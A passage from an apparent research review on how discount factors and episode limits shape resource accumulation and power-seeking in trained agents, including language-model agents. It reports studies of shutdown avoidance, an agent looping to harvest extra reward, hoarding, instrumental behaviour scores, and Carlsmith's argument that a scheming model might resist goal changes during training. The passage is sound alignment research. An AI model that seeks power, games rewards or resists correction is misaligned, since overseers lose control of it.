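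Gladstone AI, where Harris and simonsdsuo did this work, later released the code as POWERplay, an open-source toolkit for calculating POWER in other environments.

### Tagging rivals to get more apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues varied the discount factor γ in agents that learned by trial and error. Each agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each possible action, and treated the other agent as part of the environment.

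In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple. A collected apple grows back after a set number of steps. The agents can also fire a beam, and an agent that takes two hits leaves the game for a while. Tagging a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition.

Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the default discount factor (γ) was 0.99. After 40 million steps of training, Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness by how often agents fired while both agents were in the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when tagging removed a rival for longer.

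Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor fired their tagging beam more often, except where apples were very abundant. They suggest that this is because an agent benefits from tagging only later, by collecting apples while its rival is away.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an agent gives up one apple now to aim at its rival, and the rival's absence then gives it one extra apple every five steps for 25 steps. Together, the five later apples are worth more than the lost one when γ is above about 0.874. If apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them, the rival's absence adds nothing, and tagging is not worthwhile at any γ.

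A higher γ might instead have made agents better at tagging. Hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and DeepMind (2017) reported that agents with larger networks also tagged more at every level of scarcity.

Results from the second game, Wolfpack, make both explanations less certain. Two wolves chase a single prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are there. Agents with a higher γ made more captures alone. This is surprising, because a wolf that waits for its partner accepts a delay in exchange for a larger reward, which should appeal more to a patient agent.

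Leibo and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect of γ only in Gathering. In Wolfpack, a higher γ may have made learning harder, so that agents ended up hunting alone, which is easier to learn than hunting together. But in Gathering, a higher γ led to more tagging, which is harder to learn than not tagging, so neither better nor worse learning alone explains both results. Larger networks had opposite effects in the two games, increasing tagging in Gathering and reducing lone captures in Wolfpack.

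Giving agents a larger store of past steps to learn from also changed their behaviour, making them less aggressive in Gathering and more likely to hunt together in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience helps agents dodge the beam more than it helps them aim it. If an experiment changed both γ and the amount of stored experience, their effects could cancel out.

The Gathering result is only indirect evidence about resource accumulation. Apples are themselves rewards, and an agent cannot store them or use them to obtain more. Tagging gives an agent only temporary control over the apples. Each game also has a single reward function, so the experiment cannot show what most reward functions would favour. The experiment does show that agents with a longer horizon can learn to harm a competitor for a delayed gain, even though the harm itself earns no reward.

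Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained groups of agents that share a resource, and studied how excluding others relates to sustainability and inequality (*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*). The effect of γ in such a game might be hard to predict. As in the fish pond, a patient agent has a reason to let a stock grow only if others will not take it first. A higher γ could therefore lead an agent to drive others away and then harvest less.

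### How long foragers stay in a patch

The best evidence that γ changes trained agents' behaviour as theory predicts comes from a foraging task. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, placed agents in a simulated 3D world with two patches of reward. An agent gets reward at every step in a patch, but the amount falls by about 1% each time. Entering one patch refills the other. The agent therefore has to decide when to leave a declining patch and travel without reward to a fresh one.

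Without discounting, the best rule is to leave a patch when its reward per step falls below the average for the whole environment, including travel time. Biologists call this the *marginal value theorem*. An agent that discounts should stay longer, because leaving means giving up reward now for reward after the trip.

Trips in the experiment took 58 steps on average. For a trip of that length, we can calculate when an agent should leave, and how much reward it would then collect per step over the long run:

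| γ | Best number of steps in a patch | Reward per step, relative to a fresh patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 620 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 118 | 39% |
| 0.999 | 93 | 40% |
| No discounting | 91 | 40% |

Wispinski and colleagues trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount factors (γ), in episodes of 3,600 steps. On average, the agents stayed in a patch 15.8 steps longer than is optimal under the marginal value theorem. This excess was about 2.8 steps smaller for each 0.001 increase in γ. The values in the table for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 give almost exactly the same rate.

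They then compared each agent with the best policy for its own discount factor. The average difference was 0.9 steps, with a standard error of 2.8. The agents with a lower γ had therefore learned the task about as well as the others, and stayed longer because staying was better under their objective. With only 12 agents, the comparison could have missed a difference of a few steps.

At a higher γ, an optimal forager takes less from each patch before moving on but collects more reward overall, so whether it looks more acquisitive depends on the measure used, as with the fish pond. The forager never holds a stock, so the experiment tests patience in using a resource rather than in accumulating one.

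### Worse results at a high discount factor

A higher discount factor does not always lead trained foragers to collect more. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* tested ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1 in a small grid world, with ten reward distributions of different widths and ten random seeds for each. The learning algorithm kept its estimates in a table instead of a neural network.

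After 9,900 episodes, agents did best at γ = 0.938 (an effective horizon of about 16 steps) with the five narrower distributions and at γ = 0.969 (about 32 steps) with the five wider ones. Changing the size of each learning update gave a similar pattern.

An optimal agent with γ = 1 would collect at least as much total reward as any other agent, so the decline at high discount factors is probably due to imperfect learning.

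Researchers who tune γ for performance sometimes choose low values too. In tractography, agents trace nerve fibres through brain scans and get reward for following the direction of the fibres. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) reports that the best γ for most agents was between 0.5 and 0.85, below the usual range of 0.9 to 0.99.

One explanation the paper suggests is that a low γ discourages a form of cheating. An agent can collect extra reward by looping inside the brain's white matter, which lets it take more steps by keeping it out of the grey matter. The agent loses some reward when it turns round, because its path temporarily stops following the fibres. At a low γ, this loss may outweigh the reward it would collect afterwards.

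If that is right, a higher γ would encourage agents to prolong their own operation to gather more reward. But this is a hypothesis, and the paper does not report how often agents looped at each discount factor. It also notes that an earlier study found generally better results at a higher γ, and lists other differences between the experiments that could explain the disagreement.

### Saving agents with the same discount factor

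Agents in economic simulations can build up savings that bring no reward in themselves but allow more spending later, which is much closer to what the conjecture describes. However, the available studies of learned saving hold γ fixed and vary something else.

Shi trained three agents on the growth model in which the optimal share of output to save is αγ, or 39.6% at Shi's settings. The agents differed only in how much random variation the algorithm added to their choices, which determined how widely they explored.

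In one of Shi's simulations, three agents trained for the same length of time but explored to different degrees. The agent that explored least consumed almost everything it had, the one that explored most invested nearly everything, and the one in between came close to the optimal policy. All three moved closer to the optimal policy as training went on, and the one in between did so fastest.

Raising γ from 0 to 1 in this model increases the optimal saved share only from 0 to 40%, so no change in γ could justify such a wide range of behaviour. Dividing the most exploratory agent's saved share by α to infer its γ would give almost 2.5, but γ cannot exceed 1. Heavy saving by a trained agent is therefore weak evidence of a long horizon unless we also know how it explored and whether it had finished learning.

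*Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2026) rules out exploration as a cause. The simulated households start with a neural network that closely matches the optimal solution. They then update it from their own experience and always choose the level of saving that currently looks best.

Every household has γ = 0.9703 per quarter, and savings earn about 1% per quarter. Since γ(1+g) is about 0.98, the interest alone does not make saving worthwhile. But households have a reason to keep a buffer of savings, because losing a job cuts their income by more than half and they cannot borrow.

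In one experiment, two households started with the same savings. One was then unemployed for four quarters while the other stayed employed. Afterwards, the policy of the household that had been unemployed was to consume less than the optimal amount when its savings were low, and so to save more. The other household's policy was to consume more than the optimal amount at every level of savings.

So experience alone can change how much an agent saves, even if γ, the reward function and the starting policy are all the same. This complicates comparisons between discount factors, because agents with different γ behave differently and so gather different experience. An agent that saves more at first will see more of the effects of large savings, which might strengthen or weaken its tendency to save.

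Studies of saving do not vary γ, perhaps partly because economists and reinforcement learning researchers view it differently. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists usually treat the discount factor as a fixed part of an agent's preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting to tune. An economist studying household saving therefore has little reason to test several values of γ. Researchers who tune γ for performance do test several, but they usually record the score and not the agent's holdings over time.

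### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained agents on many reward functions at several values of γ or T and then measured their options or holdings. The maze calculations cover many reward functions but involve no learning. The apple and patch experiments train agents at several discount factors, but each environment has only one reward function and nothing for agents to store.

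*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) is a theoretical paper about the goals that an agent might have learned, which fit the rewards it received in training but might lead to different behaviour in a new situation. It argues that as γ rises, a higher proportion of these goals favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once but can return to some other states repeatedly.

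For example, suppose an agent can shut down now or take d steps to reach a state that it can then revisit every d steps. If both states give the same reward and nothing else does, the repeated visits are worth more than shutdown when γᵈ is above 1/2. This means γ must be above about 0.871 if d is 5, and above about 0.993 if d is 100, so more distant states meet the condition as γ rises. When the condition holds, swapping the rewards of the two states turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on.

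This argument is about shutdown rather than resources, and it is based on a count of possible goals, which doesn't establish which ones training produces. Researchers could test part of it by giving agents random reward functions and measuring how often they avoid shutdown at each γ. If the environment also contained a resource the agents could save, researchers could check whether accumulation rises along with shutdown avoidance.

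Researchers have paid even less attention to episode length. Leibo and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps throughout, and Wispinski and colleagues used 3,600. Pardo and colleagues' robot experiments compared different treatments of the time limit, but they measured movement and task performance. The prediction that agents will stop investing as a fixed end approaches therefore rests on calculations and on loosely similar behaviour, such as the hopping robot's leap just before the time limit.

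## Discounting and turn limits in the training of language-model agents

The experiments on foraging and apple-collecting agents varied γ and kept the episode length fixed. Researchers who train language models usually fix γ at 1 and adjust the limit on how much text the model may write or how many actions it may take. A few recent experiments with language models lowered γ, which clearly changed how long agents worked on a task, but none measured whether it changed what agents accumulate.

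### Why γ is usually 1

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In reinforcement learning, each token can count as an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. An episode ends when the model produces an end-of-response marker or reaches a maximum length. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely try other values.

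In many of these tasks, the model gets a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since every response ends, the return is finite without discounting. If all responses had the same length, γ would not affect which response is best, as with the trading agent that gets its only reward at a fixed final step. But a language model controls the length of its response, so a γ below 1 makes a long correct answer worth less than a short one. At γ = 0.99 per token, an ordinary value in robotics, a correct answer is worth about 0.37 after 100 tokens and 0.00004 after 1,000.

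Many researchers use GRPO, an algorithm that also favours γ = 1. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) explain in *GEM* that researchers often apply GRPO to tasks with many steps by treating the whole interaction as one action. This effectively fixes γ at 1, because there is no later step to discount. It also removes the incentive to finish quickly, so researchers who want efficient agents tune the maximum number of steps instead.

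With γ = 1, preparation doesn't reduce the agent's expected return as long as the agent finishes in time. Suppose an agent can complete a task in 10 steps with an 80% chance of success, or first spend 20 steps building a tool that raises the chance to 90%. Without discounting, it should build the tool if the limit is 50 steps, but it cannot benefit from the tool if the limit is 25. With discounting, building the tool is worthwhile only when γ²⁰ is above 8/9, so γ must be above about 0.994.

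This setup resembles the resource theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, except that a language-model agent has to finish before the turn limit. If the theory carries over to trained models, the turn limit is the main setting that determines which investments are worthwhile.

### Discounting per token and per turn

A language-model agent usually works in *turns*. In each turn, it writes a response, which may include reasoning and a command to a tool such as a search engine, and the environment replies. Designers can apply γ once per token or once per turn, and the same number means very different things in the two cases. If each turn contains 500 tokens, the settings compare as follows:

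| Setting | Effective horizon in tokens | Effective horizon in turns | Weight of a reward 10 turns away |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 per token | 100 | 0.2 | practically 0 |
| γ = 0.9999 per token | 10,000 | 20 | 61% |
| γ = 0.95 per turn | 10,000 | 20 | 60% |
| γ = 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 100% |

The unit of discounting also determines which kind of effort training discourages. Discounting per turn gives the agent a reason to take fewer actions, but not to think less before each one. Discounting per token discourages long thinking too, and it discounts two short turns no more than one turn of the same total length. A researcher studying whether γ affects investment in the outside world would probably discount per turn, because per-token discounting could make the agent plan less as well as favor earlier rewards.

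### Fewer guesses at a lower γ

Liu and colleagues tested discounting per turn in a game where the agent guesses a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the agent learns whether the number is larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the range each time and needs at most six guesses.

In a number-guessing game with γ = 1, an agent that guesses 1, 2, 3 and so on can get the same reward as one that uses binary search, provided it finds the number before the turn limit. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is discounted to 0.66 if the agent finds the number on the fifth turn and to 0.08 on the 25th. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, at several discount factors. Agents trained with a lower γ took fewer turns, and their average moved towards the optimum, which Liu and colleagues put at roughly 5.6 turns.

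So γ can change the strategy that a language model learns, at least in a small game. But in this game the quickest strategy is also the most reliable, and the agent gains nothing from preparation, so the game cannot show whether a lower γ makes an agent give up a useful investment.

### The length tax

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks where speed and correctness can conflict. Its agents worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with a limit of 50 turns. One task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. Automatic checks determine whether the final state is correct.

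Their method, ProCredit, reruns these checks after every turn and rewards the agent for any increase in the share that pass. The agent gets a further reward of 1 if it completes the whole task. Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, with three training runs for each setting, and tested them on 168 new tasks. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed, with the standard deviation across runs:

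| Model size (parameters) | γ = 0.95 per turn | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 71.5 ± 0.5 |
| 9 billion | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 78.2 ± 2.6 |
| 35 billion | 65.1 ± 7.4 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |

The difference is modest at the smallest size, given the variation between runs, but it is 10 and 14 percentage points at the two larger sizes. GiGPO, a different training method, also did better without discounting at the larger sizes and performed about the same either way at the smallest.

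Ma and colleagues call the cause a *length tax*. If an agent adds a turn that changes nothing, such as rereading a list, every later reward arrives one turn later. Its value to all earlier turns therefore falls by a fraction 1−γ, or 5% at γ = 0.95. Useful turns cause the same reduction, so at this γ a preparatory turn is worthwhile only if it raises the value of what follows by more than about 5.3%. This is the payback rule in another form.

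During training, discounting gave short attempts a large advantage. Ma and colleagues looked at groups in which every attempt at a task succeeded. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of these groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the share was 5% to 16%.

They also divided the test tasks by difficulty. For the model with 9 billion parameters, the results were:

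| Difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removed steps that the harder tasks required. Success on easy tasks also fell by almost seven points at this size, so the damage was not limited to long tasks. The smallest model lost less than one point on easy tasks and about five on medium ones.

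A rough calculation makes it doubtful that, on hard tasks, the agents gave up some success to finish sooner because their objective favoured it. If every attempt had the average length, the final reward on a hard task, discounted at γ = 0.95, would be worth about 0.039 (0.194 × 0.95³¹·²) with the undiscounted agent's behaviour and about 0.028 with the discounted agent's. The undiscounted agent therefore does better on hard tasks even when rewards are discounted. On medium tasks the two are about equal, and on easy tasks the discounted agent does slightly better.

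This calculation could be off by a fair amount because the averages include failed attempts, but it suggests that discounting also made the agents less competent at hard tasks. The training method may be partly responsible. Ma and colleagues discounted the credit for individual turns but compared whole attempts using undiscounted totals, so the agents with γ = 0.95 were learning from two objectives that sometimes conflicted.

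### When γ hardly matters

A wider range of discount factors had much smaller effects in another experiment. In *Back to the Definition*, Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. As γ rose from 0.8 to 0.99, the success rate increased from 95.6% to 96.9% in ALFWorld and from 76.3% to 81.0% in WebShop. In WebShop, however, γ = 0.9 did slightly better than γ = 0.95.

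Yao and colleagues' agents were less sensitive to γ than Ma and colleagues' agents, probably because Yao and colleagues rescale the differences between actions taken from the same situation, although the tasks and models also differed. At γ = 0.8, a reward 20 turns away counts for only about 1% of its full value, which could lead agents to neglect the early steps of a long task. But if discounting shrinks all the differences between actions by the same factor, the rescaling largely restores them.

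The same γ can therefore put strong or weak pressure on a language-model agent, depending on how the algorithm assigns credit. Comparing two published agents trained at different discount factors would provide little evidence about the effect of γ itself.

### Shorter reasoning with the same accuracy

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten models' reasoning by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning. Because they built the discount into the reward, they could still use GRPO.

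Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p, and its successful responses contain L tokens on average. When γ is close to 1, its discounted return is approximately

p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

As γ approaches 1, the term containing L vanishes, so length matters only between policies with the same p. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy in this setting has the highest possible chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest successful responses. A sufficiently mild discount therefore removes wasted steps without removing any that improve accuracy.

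But a "sufficiently mild" discount can require γ to be very close to 1. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time with 300 tokens and another succeeds 78% of the time with 200. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted return only when γ¹⁰⁰ is above 0.975, which requires γ above about 0.99975. At γ = 0.999, the less accurate policy has the higher return.

Ayoub and colleagues trained several models on mathematics problems. The results on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and the harder MATH set were:

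| Problems | Model | Average tokens, undiscounted → discounted | Accuracy, undiscounted → discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 218 → 170 | 91.06% → 91.07% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 125 → 109 | 80.87% → 81.07% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 491 → 385 | 64.80% → 64.55% |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 328 → 258 | 24.48% → 24.75% |

Accuracy held steady partly because of how the researchers chose γ. For each model and set of problems, they tried several values, kept those at which training accuracy at least matched that of the undiscounted model, and reported the one with the shortest responses. In a separate test with another model, lower values of γ shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy. The table therefore shows only that some values of γ shortened responses without reducing accuracy.

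When Ayoub and colleagues applied the discount to the entire response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting that the automatic checker needed, or dropped zeros from large numbers. The researchers also limited how far the model could change between updates, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason.

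None of the agents in these four studies could build up a stock of resources, so we cannot tell from their shorter episodes whether they became less acquisitive. An agent may finish sooner because it skips a useful investment or because it stops repeating itself. Ayoub and colleagues' theorem gives a range of γ in which discounting removes only waste, but Ma and colleagues' results on harder tasks suggest that a lower γ can also remove useful work. Distinguishing these cases would require a task with an identifiable investment, such as the tool that takes 20 steps to build.

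### What happens at the turn limit

When γ is 1, the effect of the horizon depends on how designers treat episodes that run out of time. Ma and colleagues check the state after the 50th turn and give a reward of 0 or 1, just as they would if the agent had declared itself finished. Yao and colleagues also treat the state at the turn limit as final. In both cases, the limit is a termination, so anything the agent has prepared but not yet used earns no reward unless the checks count it.

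Yang and colleagues describe methods that treat responses with too many tokens more strictly. One method, ThinkPrune, gives no reward to a response that exceeds the limit, and lowers the limit as training proceeds. Another, DAPO, subtracts a penalty that grows with the excess. An agent that keeps working after completing its task could lose its whole reward under ThinkPrune's rule, while under Ma and colleagues' rule it loses nothing as long as it does not undo its success.

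Bootstrapping at a turn limit requires an estimate of later reward, which GRPO and similar algorithms don't learn. Yang and colleagues note that most current methods for language models calculate credit from complete episodes. So a turn limit is more likely to act as a real deadline for a language-model agent than for a simulated robot whose algorithm bootstraps.

Language models may also detect the deadline more easily than the hopping robot, which needed an explicit clock. A language model can usually see its earlier turns and could count them. If the limit stays the same throughout training, the model might learn when to stop preparing and finish the task, even if nobody tells it the limit. The available studies do not report whether this happens.

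### Raising the limit during training

Higher turn limits allow longer plans, but agents do not necessarily learn to use the extra turns. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions by searching for information over several turns. With a limit of 10 turns, agents improved quickly at first, but their performance then collapsed. With a limit of five, training was more stable, but performance levelled off. Xi and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy returns, difficulty working out which actions had helped, and habits the agents picked up by chance.

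They then started training with a low turn limit and raised it in stages. On the search tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 38.3% of questions correctly after this staged training, compared with 34.0% after ordinary training.

The staged version also beat ordinary training by 4 points on a set of websites, 2 in a crafting game and about 4 in a simple grid world. Xi and colleagues report a rise from 1.5 to 50.5 in a science simulation, but 1.5 was the model's score before any reinforcement learning, so the rise does not measure the effect of staging.

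In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) lengthened the task rather than the turn limit. They linked school-level mathematics problems so that each answer became an input to the next problem, and rewarded the model only for the final answer. Training began with single problems and progressed to chains of five. Accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.8%, while a model trained only on chains of five did not improve.

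The likely reason is that success was too rare. If a model solves 3.6% of chains and makes eight attempts at each, about 75% of the groups contain no correct answer. GRPO learns by comparing the attempts within a group, so it gets no signal from these groups. For the same reason, agents might fail to learn an investment that yields a return only after many correct steps, even when the turn limit allows it and γ is 1.

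An experimenter who raised the turn limit all at once could therefore see less accumulation because training had become unstable. Raising it in stages would help, but agents with a higher final limit would then also have been trained differently. The experiments by Xi and colleagues and by Motwani and colleagues measured success and accuracy, and neither gave agents a resource to save.

### Instrumental behaviour during training

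Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, measured behaviour related to instrumental convergence as training progressed. They gave 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, the same 76 written scenarios, covering behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed the behaviour.

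| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation of example responses | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After training on preferences between responses | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5–20% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may be partly due to chance, since the rates at the neighbouring checkpoints were 34.2% and 38.2%. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of responses at the peak, compared with 88% for the final version.

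The evidence for the fall is stronger. The judgement changed on 16 scenarios between the first version in the table and the final one, and 13 of those changes were towards less instrumental behaviour. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. A larger model from the same family also showed a fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics or code give a model little reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. Another possibility is that the test's limit of 1,024 tokens cut some responses short. Reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's reasoning, so later versions may more often have run out of tokens before describing a plan.

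The study varied the stage of training but did not compare horizon settings, so it cannot show whether a longer horizon would have raised or lowered the rate. The models also responded to the scenarios only in writing, so they could describe a plan to gain resources but could not accumulate any.

### Business simulations scored on money

Language-model agents can accumulate resources in business simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and scores the agent by its final bank balance. The agent has to spend money on stock before it can sell anything, so a high score is good evidence that it can make a series of profitable investments.

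It is much weaker evidence about why the agent does so. The instructions make a large balance the goal itself, not merely a means to some other goal. An agent that follows instructions well should therefore try to earn money whatever discount factor its developers used. The year-long horizon comes from the simulation and may be very different from the length of training episodes.

A ranking of models also cannot isolate the effect of the training horizon. Models from different developers differ in size, data and training methods, and any of these differences could make one model better at business than another. Even if the models with the longest training episodes earned the most, they might simply be more competent at long tasks.

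As in the turnpike examples, the final balance also does not show how much an agent invested along the way, so researchers would need a record of cash and stock over time. To connect this record to the training horizon, they would need to compare copies of the same model that differed only in γ or the turn limit, on a task whose instructions did not ask for money.

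## Whether the training horizon still binds after training

The discount factor γ and the episode length T are settings of the training process. Training usually produces a network that turns observations into actions, and this network need not contain either number. An agent trained in 100-step episodes and then run for 10,000 steps might act as if it still had 100, or it might start investing for the longer run, depending on what it learned about the deadline.

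### Three ways to learn the same deadline

Suppose an agent can buy the machine that costs 10 units of reward and produces 1 unit per step. If it trains without discounting in episodes that terminate after 100 steps, numbered 0 to 99, and can see the step number, it should buy machines through step 88 and none after that. Suppose it learns this perfectly, and its operators then run it for 10,000 steps and tell it how long the run will be.

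| What the agent learned | Step 95 in training | Step 95 of the long run | After step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit tied to the step number | Does not buy | Does not buy | Hard to predict, since these step numbers are new to it |
| A goal about reward in the first 100 steps | Does not buy | Does not buy | Has no reason to prefer any action |
| A goal about reward at any time, and a belief that runs end after 100 steps | Does not buy | Buys | Buys while more than ten steps remain |

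All three agents earn the same reward in training, so we cannot tell from their training scores which one we have. The agent with the unlimited goal was short-sighted only because of a belief about its environment, and new information can change that belief.

### Agents run past their training length

Pardo and colleagues' hopping and cube-pushing robots kept working far beyond the length of their training episodes. But their algorithm bootstrapped at the time limit, so the robots had been learning about reward beyond it. Their success doesn't show that an agent trained with a real deadline will consider reward after that deadline.

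An experiment with keys and boxes bears more directly on resource accumulation, although it did not vary the horizon. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes agents that were rewarded for opening boxes, each of which required one key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered boxes in testing, the agents still collected many keys, most of which had no box left to open.

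An agent can therefore hoard a resource because gathering it led to reward in training, even when it no longer has any use. Ngo and colleagues suggest that this could happen on a larger scale, because many real-world tasks require resources and training might consistently reinforce acquiring them until acquisition becomes a goal of its own. Lowering γ then would have little effect, just as it has little effect on an agent rewarded for every coin it holds.

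Continuing to train the agent while it runs may not fix the problem in time. In another example from the same paper, an agent that was still learning chopped down every tree before it learned to leave some to grow back.

### Goals that reach past the episode

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether training would produce a goal with no time limit. He defines the *incentivized episode* as the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to care about the consequences of its actions. This span may be longer or shorter than what designers call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation.

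A model that earns reward for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes could learn the goal of collecting coins within those ten minutes, or over all time. The second is a *beyond-episode goal*. Carlsmith's main reason for expecting such goals is that goals do not have time limits by default. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn the goal of solving the problem, without the time limit.

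He adds that a model may not measure time as its designers do. It might learn to finish within 100 clicks, and it is unclear how that limit would apply when a user waits a day between messages. Ngo and colleagues make a related argument from generalization. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, learned to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French. A more capable model might similarly extend its goals to longer time frames, especially if a goal with fewer restrictions is simpler to represent.

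The first argument against models developing beyond-episode goals is that training never directly favours such goals and works against them whenever they reduce reward. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it scores nothing, and training makes such letters less likely. Carlsmith also doubts that small changes to a network can easily turn a short-term goal into a long-term one. He compares this to making tiny changes in the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, hoping to make him care about the distant future.

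In the machine example, an agent that wanted machines to run forever and ignored the end of the episode might buy one at each of the last ten steps. It would lose 55 units of reward, so training would discourage these purchases. But an agent that wants reward no matter when it comes, and correctly expects the run to stop, loses nothing. This suggests that real deadlines teach agents not to ignore the deadline, but don't necessarily discourage goals that would outlast it.

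Designers could target the agent's goal directly by offering it trades in which it gives up coins now for more coins after the episode, and training it to refuse. Carlsmith thinks this could work well early on. But once a model understands that it is in training, it might refuse the trade to keep its trainers from changing its goal. Neither claim is backed by data on how often it holds, and Carlsmith calls for experiments.

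Bootstrapping complicates the definition of an incentivized episode. Carlsmith counts only consequences that actually happen and then affect the updates, and sets aside pressure from predictions of later consequences. An agent that bootstraps when an episode is truncated learns from such predictions, so it can have a short incentivized episode in his sense and still be under direct pressure to plan far ahead.

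### Hidden incentives from an outer loop

Designers can also lengthen the horizon without touching γ or T. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test for this, in which an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. The reward at each step depends on the present action and the previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
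|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 now and adds 1 at the next step, so it is a very short-term investment, worthwhile when γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent should always defect. Agents trained with a basic learning algorithm almost always learned to do so.

They then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. It trains several agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations and short intervals, agents often learned to cooperate, even though γ was still 0 in each agent's own updates.

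Selection by score favours cooperation because an agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. This held even when the interval was a single step, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit. For a similar reason, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0 and no outer loop.

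As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between copies of the environment at every step, so that each agent's investment benefited whichever agent came next. This lowered cooperation to near its original level in most settings, though it still reached 20% in one with ten agents. The remedy failed in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training led to larger changes in users' interests.

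These agents had a single adjustable parameter and an investment that paid off after one step, so the result is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in a large system. Carlsmith expects outer loops to apply weaker pressure than the main training updates. But even in ordinary research, someone who trains ten agents at γ = 0.9 and keeps the one with the highest undiscounted score is also selecting for a longer horizon.

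### Counting the goals that fit training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar base their argument about shutdown on a count of the goals an agent might have learned, with each goal represented as a reward function. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so the set contains both "reach the coin" and "reach the end".

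Suppose the agent enters a new situation from which it can never return to a state it saw in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to other new states. The training data do not constrain the rewards of these new states, so if a reward function is consistent with the data, it remains consistent when we swap the rewards of any two of them.

Let R be a *recurrent state*, one that the agent can keep returning to, and let V be the expected number of visits to R, with later visits discounted. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once. The proof then takes three steps:

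1. Suppose shutdown is optimal. Its reward must be at least V times the reward of R.
2. If V is above 1 and rewards are never negative, the shutdown reward must be larger than the reward of R.
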